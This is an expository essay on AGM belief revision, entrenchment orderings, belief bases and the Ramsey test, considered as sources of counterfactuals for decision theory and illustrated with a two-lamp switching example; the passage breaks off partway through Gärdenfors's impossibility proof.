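# Belief revision theory as a source of counterfactuals for decision-making

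## What a decision asks of a counterfactual

Belief revision theory is the formal study of how a set of beliefs should change to take in a new sentence, especially one that contradicts some of them. Its guiding principle, minimal change, is to accept the new sentence and restore consistency while keeping as many of the other beliefs as possible. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version in 1985. People usually read it as a theory of learning, in which an agent hears something unexpected and has to work out what to stop believing.

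In decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent choosing among several actions must judge what would happen if it took each one. It will take only one, so its judgements about the others are counterfactuals, claims about what would happen under a condition that does not hold. A natural method for making these judgements is to keep one's picture of the world the same except for the action and whatever has to change with it. Belief revision theory studies such minimal changes, so it seems a natural source for the method, though it may provide only a general form that something else, such as a theory of causes, has to fill in.

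### Scoring an action by supposing it

Let a *possible world* be a complete assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language in use. Many theories of rational choice give an action a the score

U(a) = Σ_w P_a(w) · u(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, u(w) is the value of w to the agent, and P_a(w) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does a. To suppose a sentence is to treat it as true for the sake of argument and to adjust one's other opinions to fit. The agent works out U for each option and takes one with the highest score.

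Nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying how P_a depends on a. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, calls every theory of this form "suppositional" and requires only that P_a be a probability function that assigns probability 1 to a. This condition is so weak that it permits a P_a on which raising one's hand makes the moon vanish.

The well-known theories define P_a differently. Evidential decision theory takes P_a to be the agent's probabilities conditional on a, the ones it would have on learning that it does a. In causal decision theory, P_a has to reflect what the action brings about. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proposals for doing this differ in how much they take to be settled. The earliest, from Stalnaker and from Gibbard and Harper, assume there is a fact about which outcome each action would produce. Lewis and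 Skyrms assume only a fact about the chance of each outcome, and Sobel and Joyce assume neither. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, defines P_a as whatever function plays this role in the formula, and adds that decision theorists disagree about which one does.

### Two kinds of supposition

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in supposing. The usual illustration is a pair of conditionals from the philosopher Ernest Adams (1970) about Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy in Dallas: "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did," and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." The first is hard to deny, but the second is doubtful and would be true only if there had been something like a second gunman.

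To suppose a sentence *indicatively* is to adjust one's opinions as one would on learning that it is true. To suppose it *subjunctively* is to adjust them to how things would be if something, no matter what, made it true. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) explain why the two ways of supposing that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy lead to different verdicts on whether someone else did. Under the indicative supposition, one can still use the premise that someone shot Kennedy, because the evidence for it does not depend on who fired. (If the only evidence that anyone shot the Romanovs were evidence that the Bolsheviks did, then learning that the Bolsheviks did not would be a reason to doubt that anyone had.) Under the subjunctive supposition, one can no longer use that premise and needs to know what the situation in Dallas was beforehand, including whether anyone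 else was planning to shoot.

Elstein and Williams conclude that the subjunctive supposition leaves it unsettled whether someone else shot Kennedy. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, accept that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed, because they judge a world where Oswald fires and misses to be more like the actual one than a world with a second shooter. The same subjunctive supposition has led to two different conclusions, so supposing subjunctively does not by itself determine what to carry over from the actual world.

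*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the contrast with an office worker, Alice, who supposes that the fire alarm goes off. Her probability that there is a fire rises from 0.005 to 0.032 if she supposes the alarm indicatively, but stays at 0.005 if she supposes it subjunctively. Her probability that people will evacuate the building rises from 0.16 to 0.98 either way. If Alice were deciding whether to set off the alarm herself, she should use the subjunctive probabilities, since pressing a button does not start a fire. Gebharter and colleagues also point out that grammar is an unreliable guide to which kind of supposition is being made. "If the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle" is subjunctive in form, yet the flag is only evidence of where the King is.

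Elstein and Williams use this distinction to state both decision theories with the same formula for U(a). The theories differ only in the kind of supposition used to define P_a, which is indicative in the evidential theory and subjunctive in the causal one.

### The two-lamp decision

The following decision problem adapts an example from *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024). Lamps A and B are in separate rooms. The agent can see neither, but believes that both are on or both are off. It may switch on lamp B (if B is already on, it stays on), which reduces its payoff by 1. It receives 10 if lamp A is on. B's switch is not connected to lamp A.

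With only the sentences "A is on" and "B is on" in the language, there are four worlds: both lamps on, only A on, only B on, and neither. The agent's *belief set* consists of the sentences it is committed to and everything that follows logically from them. We can also describe it by the worlds it leaves open, here "both" and "neither".

The agent should leave the switch alone. It then ends with 10 rather than 9 if lamp A is on, and with 0 rather than −1 if lamp A is off.

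For now, let the sentence "B is on" stand for the action of switching on lamp B, and let p be the agent's probability that both lamps are on. Leaving the switch alone changes nothing and scores 10p. Supposing "B is on" subjunctively keeps lamp A as it was in each open world, so "both" stays as it is and "neither" becomes "only B". Switching then scores 10p − 1. (The four worlds record only the lamps, so the 1 for switching is subtracted separately.) Supposing "B is on" indicatively gives the wrong score, because an agent that learned that lamp B was on would rule out "neither", conclude that lamp A was on too, and score switching at 10 − 1 = 9. If p is one half, leaving the switch alone scores 5, and the agent scores switching at 9 when the correct figure is 4. The agent will switch on lamp B whenever p is below 0.9, even though the lamp is worth nothing to it and switching lowers its score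 by 1.

Bonanno's version has no payoffs, but it contains the same contrast. An agent stands outside two rooms whose lights have motion-activated switches. In one scenario, nobody has entered either room and a camera snapshot shows that the light in Room B is on, so the agent should conclude that the light in Room A is on too. In the other, the agent watches a robot enter Room B. The light there must now be on, whatever its earlier state, but the light in Room A may be on or off. In both scenarios the agent learns something, whereas a decision requires supposing something. Bonanno argues that the formal theories of both kinds of change serve equally well as theories of supposition, and that their axioms don't refer to whether the world has changed.

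An evidential decision theorist need not make the mistake about the lamps. Learning that lamp B is on gives them evidence about lamp A, but learning "I have just switched lamp B on" gives them none. The mistake comes partly from describing an action only by its result, since "B is on" leaves out how the lamp came to be on.

### Six tests

A theory that is to supply P_a for decisions in general has to pass six tests.

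1. It must yield an answer for actions that the agent believes it will not take. An agent certain that both lamps are off still has to score switching on lamp B, although "B is on" is false in every world it leaves open.
2. It must hold fixed what the action does not affect. In the example, that is lamp A.
3. It must let the action's effects follow. If B's switch also worked a third lamp, then supposing that the agent uses the switch should light that lamp too. A theory that altered nothing beyond the supposed sentence would pass the second test and fail this one.
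4. It must give graded answers. Suppose someone offers the agent, for 4, a ticket that pays 10 if lamp A is on. The agent should buy if its probability for lamp A is above 0.4, and a belief set that merely leaves both cases open does not settle the matter.
5. It must handle sequences. To score the plan "switch on B, then look into the other room, then decide about A", the agent has to make one change after another, so the first must leave enough structure behind to guide the second.
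6. It must say where its ordering of worlds comes from. Theories of minimal change typically rank worlds by plausibility or by similarity, and the ranking does much of the work.

The first test matters most to researchers who study *embedded agents*, agents that are part of the environment they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, which has a value even for buttons nobody presses. An embedded agent has no such function. Its choice is part of the environment, so an agent that knows the environment well enough may also know what it will choose. The paper's example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows it will take the ten gives probability 0 to taking the five, so the ordinary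 ratio for probabilities conditional on taking the five is 0/0. In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski adds that the agent may then make an absurd prediction, for example that it would have to be blind to take the five. This does no harm as long as the agent takes the ten. The worry is an agent that knows it will take the five and has equally absurd expectations about the ten, which it never corrects because it never takes the ten. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions can end up in this position.

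More recent work shows how much a decision can depend on the predictions an agent uses for actions to which it gives probability 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent needs predictions for all its options, even those it is certain not to take, and the paper obtains them as a limit. It takes a sequence of models in which every action has positive probability, lets the sequence converge on the agent's actual beliefs, and uses the limits of the conditional predictions. One example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the models give probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, with ε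 shrinking to 0. In the limit each agent is certain that both will cooperate, and also predicts that if it defected the other would defect too, so cooperating is best.

If the leftover probability ε goes to "I defect and the other cooperates" instead, the limit is still certain mutual cooperation, but defecting now looks better. The agent's beliefs about what will actually happen give it no reason to prefer one sequence over the other. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such counterfactuals "requires making assumptions".

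No choice of P_a can pass the second test in every case. Elga considers an agent that gives a certain deterministic theory of the laws of nature, D, a probability above one half. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. The agent is certain that it can influence neither the laws nor the past, so supposing that it raises its hand, or that it does not, should not change the probability of D or H. But if D holds and the hand goes up, H is true, so on the first supposition H is at least as probable as D. If D holds and the hand stays down, H is false, so on the second supposition not-H is at least as probable as D. If neither supposition changes either probability, then P(H) ≥ P(D) and 1 − P(H) ≥ P(D). Adding the two gives P(D) ≤ 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that P(D) is above one half. At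 least one supposition must therefore change the probability of D or H, even though the agent is certain that it can influence neither. The two-lamp decision doesn't raise this problem, so Elga's result doesn't excuse getting that decision wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether the worlds ordered as closest should depart from the actual laws or from the actual past, and either departure can be defended as the minimal change. On Lewis's account, as Kment presents it, the closest worlds in which a person acts otherwise match the actual past until shortly before the act, then depart from it through a small violation of the actual laws. On a rival account, the closest worlds obey the actual laws throughout and differ from the actual world, perhaps very slightly, at every earlier time.

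Even given an ordering, "minimal" has two readings, which Eva and colleagues call global and local. On the global reading, the agent looks for the new belief set that is most like the old one as a whole. On the local reading, it takes each world it leaves open, moves to the nearest world where the supposition holds, and collects the results. In the lamp example, an agent following the global reading keeps "both" and discards "neither", while one following the local reading moves "neither" to "only B". Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory describes global change.

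## AGM revision and entrenchment orderings

AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, covers three ways of changing a belief set. Let K be a belief set, let p and q now stand for sentences, and let ¬p be the negation of p. Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow logically from X.

*Expansion* adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains ¬p, the result is inconsistent and therefore contains every sentence of the language. *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. *Revision*, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency. AGM builds revision out of contraction and expansion by a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, the Levi identity:

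K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first stops believing ¬p, which makes room for p, and then adds p.

Expansion is mechanical, so the difficult step is contraction. Deleting ¬p is not enough, because other beliefs may together entail it, and logic seldom settles which of them should go. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh 1999) gives the example of someone who believes that the country of Saturnia is hot and that Urania is cold, and then discovers that the two have very similar climates. At least one of the beliefs has to go, but neither logic nor AGM determines which. AGM lists conditions that any acceptable method of revision should meet.

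### The eight postulates

1. *Closure*: K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p). Whatever follows from the new beliefs is among them.
2. *Success*: p ∈ K ∗ p. The agent accepts the new sentence.
3. *Inclusion*: K ∗ p ⊆ K + p. The agent adds nothing except p and what follows from p together with its old beliefs.
4. *Preservation*: if ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p. If the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up.
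5. *Consistency*: if p is consistent, so is K ∗ p.
6. *Extensionality*: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q. Only the content of the new sentence matters, not its wording.
7. *Superexpansion*: K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q. Revising by "p and q" yields nothing that the agent could not get by revising by p and then simply adding q.
8. *Subexpansion*: if ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q). If q is consistent with the result of revising by p, then revising by "p and q" yields everything that the agent would get by revising by p and adding q.

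In *Belief Revision I*, Huber (2013) calls the fourth postulate Preservation, while other authors use "Vacuity" for a closely related version. Closure, Success, Inclusion and Preservation together imply that if p is consistent with K, then K ∗ p equals K + p. Superexpansion and Subexpansion constrain the agent's revisions by different sentences so that they fit a single ordering.

### The lamps when B's state is open

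In the two-lamp decision, the agent has not ruled out that B is on, so it revises by simply adding "B is on". It keeps its belief that the lamps match and concludes that A is on. It therefore scores switching at 9, the same mistake it made earlier under indicative supposition. The postulates alone produce this result, so the agent can't avoid it by ranking its beliefs differently.

Preservation is only one way of trading off two kinds of change, retracting old beliefs and adding new ones. In *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, Schulte (2001) calls a revision minimal if no other revision that accepts the new sentence retracts less without adding more, or adds less without retracting more. In his example, a cognitive scientist's only relevant belief is that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. She can keep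 the conditional and conclude that no machine is intelligent, which adds a strong new belief, or drop the conditional and stay neutral about other machines, which gives up an old one. Both responses are minimal in Schulte's sense, but Preservation requires her to keep the conditional.

The lamps have the same structure. The agent could drop "if B is on, A is on" and stay neutral about A. Its belief set would then be Cn("B is on"), which leaves open "both" and "only B". Those are exactly the worlds that result from switching on B in "both" and in "neither". So the right answer is a minimal change by Schulte's definition, and Preservation rules it out. (Gärdenfors himself proved that Preservation also clashes with a natural way of defining conditionals by revision.)

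An agent that is still deliberating has usually not ruled out any of its options, so the open case is the ordinary one. For an open option, AGM revision amounts to discarding the worlds in which the agent does something else. The agent should respond the same way to learning that it has taken the option, so AGM gives indicative supposition here. Orderings matter only for options that the agent believes it will not take. Oddly, this means the agent's opinion of an action can change merely because it becomes sure that it won't perform it. While the agent thinks that lamp B may be on, it has to conclude that lamp A is on if B is. Once it is sure that both lamps are off, it may have an ordering on which A would stay off if B were on.

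One defence is that the action was badly described. If the agent has a separate sentence for "I switch on B", or dated sentences that distinguish B's state before the action from its state afterwards, it can believe that the lamps match unless it touches the switch. Its open worlds then include some in which it switches on B while A is off, and revising by "I switch on B" keeps those worlds. This gives the right answer, but only because the agent already believed that its switching has no bearing on A.

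The defence does not help where the action itself is evidence. Suppose one of two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma has not yet decided but believes that both will choose alike, so its beliefs leave open only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If it revises by "I cooperate", it will believe that the other cooperates too. An evidential decision theorist may accept that conclusion, but a causal decision theorist can't, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

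### Entrenchment

When the new sentence contradicts K, the postulates allow many different revisions, and Gärdenfors proposed using an entrenchment ordering to narrow the choice. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday, more firmly that it will rain on Tuesday, and most firmly that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. She has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief that forecasts are reliable, and she gives up the one about Wednesday because it is less entrenched.

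The notation p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q. Gärdenfors gave five postulates for the ordering.

1. *Transitivity*: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
2. *Dominance*: if p entails q, then p ≤ q. An agent that gives up q has to give up p as well, so q can't be the easier one to lose.
3. *Conjunctiveness*: p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). An agent that gives up "p and q" has to give up p or q. Together with Dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part.
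4. *Minimality*: if K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for every q. Sentences that the agent does not believe are at the bottom.
5. *Maximality*: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth. Only logical truths are at the top.

The ordering then determines contraction. A belief q stays in K ÷ p if and only if p < (p ∨ q), or p is a logical truth and so impossible to remove. Combined with the Levi identity, this gives a rule for revision, which Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh’s Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, state as follows: for consistent p,

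q ∈ K ∗ p if and only if ¬p < (¬p ∨ q)

This condition is easier to read with the disjunction written as a conditional. "Not p, or q" is the *material* conditional "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. The conditionals "if p, then q" and "if p, then not q" are together equivalent to ¬p, so ¬p is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. The agent therefore believes q after revising by p exactly when "if p, then q" is more entrenched than "if p, then not q".

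This confirms the result for the open case. When the agent believes only that the lamps match, it believes "if B is on, A is on" but not "if B is on, A is off". By Minimality, the second conditional is at the bottom of every entrenchment ordering and the first is higher, so the agent must conclude that A is on.

Now suppose instead that the agent believes both lamps are off. Then it believes both conditionals, simply because B is off and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. The belief set can't decide between them, so everything depends on the ordering. Leaving the switch alone scores 0, and the score of switching varies:

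| More entrenched conditional | Belief about A after revising by "B is on" | Score of switching on B |
|---|---|---|
| "If B is on, A is off" | A is off | −1 |
| "If B is on, A is on" | A is on | 9 |
| Neither | None | −1 or 9 |

All three orderings satisfy the five postulates. Only the one in the first row gives the correct score.

### Spheres of worlds

In 1988 Adam Grove gave an equivalent model that uses possible worlds and the nested spheres of David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. The worlds that K leaves open form the centre, and each larger sphere adds less plausible worlds. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere containing a world where p is true, and then leaves open only the p-worlds in that sphere. If p is true at some world in the centre, the agent keeps only worlds from the centre, which is Preservation again. If both lamps are off, the centre is "neither", and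 the agent gets the right answer only if "only B" is in a smaller sphere than "both".

The 1985 paper used a third construction, *partial meet* contraction. To remove a sentence from K, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that do not entail it, selects the best of these, and keeps the sentences that all the selected subsets share. With both lamps off, removing "B is off" leaves two such subsets, the consequences of "A is off" and the consequences of "the lamps match". An agent that selects the first and then adds "B is on" expects A to stay off, while one that selects the second expects A to be on. An agent that considers the two equally good keeps only what they share and has no opinion about A.

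According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), all three constructions produce exactly the revisions that satisfy the eight postulates, provided that the agent selects subsets by a transitive preference. In terms of worlds, a belief is more entrenched the further one has to go from the centre to find a world where it is false. An agent can therefore rank sentences, worlds or subsets, whichever is convenient, but it needs the same information in each case, which none of the constructions provides.

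### What ranks the beliefs

Gärdenfors's criterion for entrenchment was a belief's explanatory power and overall informational value. By this criterion, an agent that must give up either a law of nature or a single matter of fact should generally keep the law. This is sensible advice for an inquirer but poor advice for an agent working out the effects of its actions.

Suppose a caretaker has for years switched both lamps on at dusk and off at dawn, and the agent has come to believe that they always match. Both are off now. The generalisation explains and predicts much, whereas "B is off" describes only one moment, so the generalisation is more entrenched by Gärdenfors's criterion. "If B is on, A is on" follows from the generalisation, so by Dominance it is at least as entrenched, and therefore more entrenched than "B is off". Revising by "B is on" then makes the agent believe that A is on.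 This would be a good inference if the agent had seen a light in B's window, but it is a mistake when the agent is deciding whether to press B's switch, and it leaves the agent 1 worse off.

Sophia's ordering fails in the same way if she is the forecaster. It was reasonable to expect rain on Wednesday after hearing a reliable forecast of it. But if she is deciding what to announce and supposes "the forecast predicts rain" by the same ordering, she will conclude that announcing rain would prevent a sunny Wednesday.

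An obvious repair is for the agent to entrench its beliefs about wiring most deeply. "If B is on, A is off" could then be the more entrenched conditional whenever A is off and B's switch does not affect A. The ordering would give the right answers, but the agent would have obtained it from its knowledge of causes rather than from explanatory value.

Entrenchment can also be explained by the agent's dispositions. On the usual understanding, which Rott describes in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, p is more entrenched than q if the agent would keep p and give up q on learning, or supposing, that they are not both true. Entrenchment in this sense can organise an agent's judgements, because the agent's choices between pairs of sentences determine all its other revisions. But it can't be the source of those judgements, since the ordering only records how the agent would revise. Programmers face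 the same problem. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM requires orderings of this kind but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

### Levi's coin

If an agent already believes it will perform an action, revising by that belief changes nothing, so the agent can't use the revision to find out whether the outcome it expects depends on the action. It might try removing the belief first, then adding it back and seeing which of its other beliefs return.

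AGM makes this procedure useless because of a postulate for contraction called *Recovery*:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

By Recovery, an agent that removes p and then adds it again gets back every belief it started with. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Levi, someone believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. To find out whether it would have landed heads if tossed, they first remove "it was tossed". They must also remove "it landed heads", because it entails that there was a toss. When they add "it was tossed" again, by Recovery they also get back "it landed heads", so they seem to have found out that the coin was bound to land heads.

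The reason is that contraction never removes the material conditional "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads". In general, K ÷ p keeps "if p, then q" for every q in K, so adding p restores q. The agent believed the conditional only because it believed that the coin landed heads, but contraction keeps it as though the agent had independent grounds for it.

Recovery gives strange results outside such suppositions as well. If someone who believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, stops believing he is a criminal without coming to believe that he isn't one, they must also stop believing he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, Recovery requires them to believe once more that he is a mass murderer. Nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for logically closed belief sets that avoids Recovery. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative,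 severe withdrawal, in which q survives the removal of p only if q is more entrenched than p. But then, if a scholar believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of those beliefs can't be given up without the other.

AGM *revision* avoids the problem, but it does not benefit from Recovery either. Rott points out that the two steps of the Levi identity lose whatever information Recovery preserves. Removing ¬p leaves conditionals of the form "if not p, then q", which have no further use once the agent adds p.

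### Belief bases

The usual way to avoid this result in the coin example is to use a *belief base*, a set of sentences that the agent holds independently and from which the rest of the belief set follows. Suppose the base contains "the coin was tossed", "it landed heads" and some unrelated background beliefs. Removing "it was tossed" also removes "it landed heads", as before. But the conditional "if it was tossed, it landed heads" was never in the base, so contraction doesn't preserve it, and adding "it was tossed" back doesn't restore "it landed heads".

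Bases also record which beliefs are the reasons for which, and belief sets don't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe has these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the proposal and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. They have the same belief set. When both learn that the party will not support the proposal, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't. AGM can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different orderings, but the bases explain the difference.

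The case in which both lamps are off fits this pattern. An agent with the basic beliefs "A is off" and "B is off" resembles Abe. After revising by "B is on", it still believes that A is off, which is the right answer. An agent with the basic beliefs "B is off" and "the lamps match" resembles Bob, and after the same revision it concludes that A is on. Neither agent needs an entrenchment ordering to reach its conclusion.

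Bases therefore go some way towards passing the sixth test, since they show where the priorities come from. But they record the agent's evidence rather than how the lamps depend on each other, and evidence can link two lamps that no wire connects. The second agent, for example, may have looked at B and relied on a trustworthy report that the lamps match. Its reasons for believing that A is off are good, and they involve B, but A's being off doesn't depend on B.

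Bases don't help in the open case either. An agent whose only basic belief is that the lamps match has no contradiction to resolve when it supposes that B is on, so it keeps that belief and concludes that A is on. Schulte shows that minimality favours this answer when only changes to the base count, because a minimal revision then adds only the new sentence and removes only what consistency requires. Staying neutral about A was also a minimal change for belief sets, but it isn't for bases, because the agent would have to discard a basic belief that consistency doesn't require it to remove.

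### Whether AGM change is minimal

Although AGM's advocates usually present it as a theory of minimal change, the eight postulates allow an agent to respond to any information that contradicts its beliefs by keeping only what follows from that information. Parikh calls this the trivial revision, as do Aravanis and colleagues. It adds p to K if the two are consistent, and otherwise sets K ∗ p = Cn(p). In Grove's picture, all the worlds outside the centre are in one large sphere. An agent that believed both lamps were off and then supposed "B is on" would lose its beliefs about A, the weather, its own name and everything else that doesn't follow from B's being on.

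Rott argues that adding another postulate would not fix this, because the idea of minimal change is itself unclear. He attacks two maxims that writers on belief revision, himself included, have often given as the rationale for their theories. The first is to change one's old beliefs as little as possible, and the second is to give up the least entrenched beliefs when some must be given up.

He argues against the maxim of least change by proving that it does not single out any revision. Belief sets that are consistent, closed under logic, and accept a sentence contradicting K can be compared by listing the beliefs each one loses or gains relative to K. For any two different sets, neither list includes the other. For example, suppose two agents believe that lamps A and B are both off, and then revise by "B is on". One keeps "A is off", while the other forgets about A. The forgetful agent loses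 "A is off", but the other gains "B is on and A is off", which the forgetful one does not. Neither list includes the other, even though the forgetful agent seems to have changed more. Every candidate is therefore minimal by this standard. One can allow them all, or keep only what they have in common, which produces the trivial revision.

Counting only losses is worse, because an agent that loses as few beliefs as possible ends up with an opinion on every question, as Alchourrón and Makinson had already found in 1982. Suppose the agent believes that lamp B is off and has no opinion about whether it is raining. It then believes both "if B is on, it is raining" and "if B is on, it is not raining". When it supposes that B is on, it must drop at least one of these conditionals to stay consistent. To minimize its losses, it drops only one, and the other gives it an opinion about the rain. The same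 argument applies to every other question it had left open. Rott also shows that counting only the loss of *true* beliefs has the same result.

The maxim about entrenchment fails too, as the lamps show in an example with the same structure as Rott's. An agent believes that both lamps are off and ranks the worlds, from most to least plausible, as "neither", "only A", "only B", "both". "A is off" is first false in "only A", while "if B is on, A is on" is first false in "only B", a less plausible world, so the conditional is more entrenched. Together the two beliefs entail that B is off. When the agent supposes that B is on, it should therefore, according to the maxim, give up the less entrenched belief, "A is off". But the most plausible world where B is on is "only B", so under AGM the agent keeps "A is off" and gives up the conditional. That happens to be the correct verdict about the lamps.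 AGM yields it because "if B is on, A is off" is still more entrenched, a belief the maxim leaves out by comparing only the two beliefs in conflict.

Defenders of the view that AGM revision makes minimal changes can cite Grove's theorem, which shows that every AGM revision moves to the nearest worlds in some ordering. Rott answers that the postulates don't limit what an agent may lose when new information contradicts its beliefs, so a theorem showing that the constructions match the postulates can't supply a limit either. One could also reverse the ordering and describe the same revision as a move to the *farthest* worlds. I think Rott's reply is right as far as decisions are concerned, because "nearest" only describes where worlds fall in a given ordering and gives no reason to prefer that ordering to another.

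### Parikh's relevance condition

Parikh added a condition to rule out the trivial revision. An agent that believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, and then meets Susan and finds that she isn't beautiful, should still believe that Barbara is rich. In general, suppose that K consists of the consequences of two sentences x and y that have no vocabulary in common, and that the new sentence p uses only the vocabulary of x. Then the agent must revise the consequences of x by p as if they were all it believed, and keep y.

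AGM by itself does not guarantee this. Aravanis and colleagues give the example of an agent that believes two unrelated sentences, revises by the negation of one, and ends up rejecting both, all within the eight postulates. Parikh doubted the seventh and eighth postulates and proved his condition consistent with the other six. Later work, which Aravanis and colleagues report, showed that it is consistent with all eight. Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, show how to modify AGM operations so that they satisfy it. (It does conflict with the best-known rules for repeated revision.)

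With both lamps off, the condition gives the right result. The belief set divides into "A is off" and "B is off", and "B is on" concerns only B, so the agent must keep believing that A is off. Aravanis and colleagues show that when K contains every sentence or its negation, as it does here, the condition requires sentences with more independent support to be more entrenched. "If B is on, A is off" follows from "B is off" and, separately, from "A is off", while "if B is on, A is on" follows only from "B is off". The first conditional is therefore more entrenched, and the agent leaves the switch alone. The ordering here comes from the way the belief set divides into parts.

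But when B's state is open, the agent believes only that the lamps match. This belief can't be split into separate beliefs about each lamp, so the condition protects nothing and Preservation again gives the wrong answer.

Even with both lamps off, the verdict depends on which sentences count as atomic, that is, as not built out of others. In an example from Parikh, his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together, so either both are home or neither is. He finds it natural to take "both or neither are home" and "Uma is home" as his atomic sentences. At first he believes that the children are together and that Uma is not home. When he finds Uma at home, he keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home. If he had instead taken "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home" as atomic, the condition would have required him to keep believing that Vikram was not home.

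The vocabulary for the lamps can be changed in the same way. If the atomic sentences are "the lamps match" and "B is on", the agent's belief that both lamps are off divides into "the lamps match" and "B is off". Revising by "B is on" must now preserve the belief that the lamps match, so the agent concludes that A is on. Only the vocabulary has changed, not the worlds or the initial belief set. "Together" is a sensible choice for Parikh, who is finding out where his children are. But "the lamps match" is a bad choice for an agent at B's switch, because pressing the switch when both lamps are off changes whether they match and leaves A as it was. To choose the right vocabulary, the agent has to know what the switch affects.

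## The Ramsey test and two impossibility theorems

An agent that knows what B's switch affects could store this knowledge with its other beliefs, in sentences such as "if I switched on B, A would stay as it is". To score an option, it would then look up what it believes would happen if it took that option. For this it needs a rule for accepting conditionals, and the obvious one is the *Ramsey test*: accept "if p, then q" exactly when one would believe q after changing one's beliefs to accept p. If p > q stands for the conditional and conditionals can belong to K, the test is

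p > q ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K ∗ p

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that no AGM revision satisfies the Ramsey test except in trivial cases. David Lewis had already proved in 1976 that a similar rule for probabilities fails.

### From a footnote to a rule

The test comes from a footnote Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are in doubt about p, Ramsey thought they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. If one of them is certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker turned this into a procedure for every case: add p to one's beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires without giving up p, and check whether q is then true.

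An agent that is sure it won't take an option is like the person who is certain that p is false. Günther and Sisti (2022) argue in *Ramsey's conditionals* that Stalnaker and most later writers overlooked Ramsey's treatment of this case. They discuss his example of someone who leaves a piece of cake uneaten because he believes it would upset his stomach, while a friend thinks it would not have. The two agree on every fact, since he did not eat the cake and has no stomach ache. They differ only in the general rules they use to draw inferences, which for Ramsey include causal laws. Two agents can therefore have the same factual beliefs and still disagree about what an action would have done.

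Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, take K ∗ p to mean the result of learning p, which makes it indicative supposition. They restrict the Ramsey test to what they call epistemic conditionals, which express how a person would respond to information. The test gives wrong verdicts on ontic conditionals, which are about how the world would be. Conditionals about one's own options are usually ontic, even when their grammar is indicative. "If Oswald does not kill Kennedy, no one else will", said before the shooting, makes the same claim as "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, no one else would have", said afterwards.

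An agent could still apply the test to its options by letting K ∗ p be the result of supposing p subjunctively. Gärdenfors's theorem applies to any operation that obeys three of the AGM postulates, whatever kind of supposition it represents.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

*Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) proves that the Ramsey test is incompatible with Success, Consistency and Preservation, provided that the agent could have a modest variety of beliefs.

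The first step in the proof is to show that the test makes revision *monotone*, meaning that if K ⊆ H, then K ∗ p ⊆ H ∗ p. If q is in K ∗ p, then by the test p > q is in K. Since H contains everything in K, p > q is also in H, so by the test again q is in H ∗ p.

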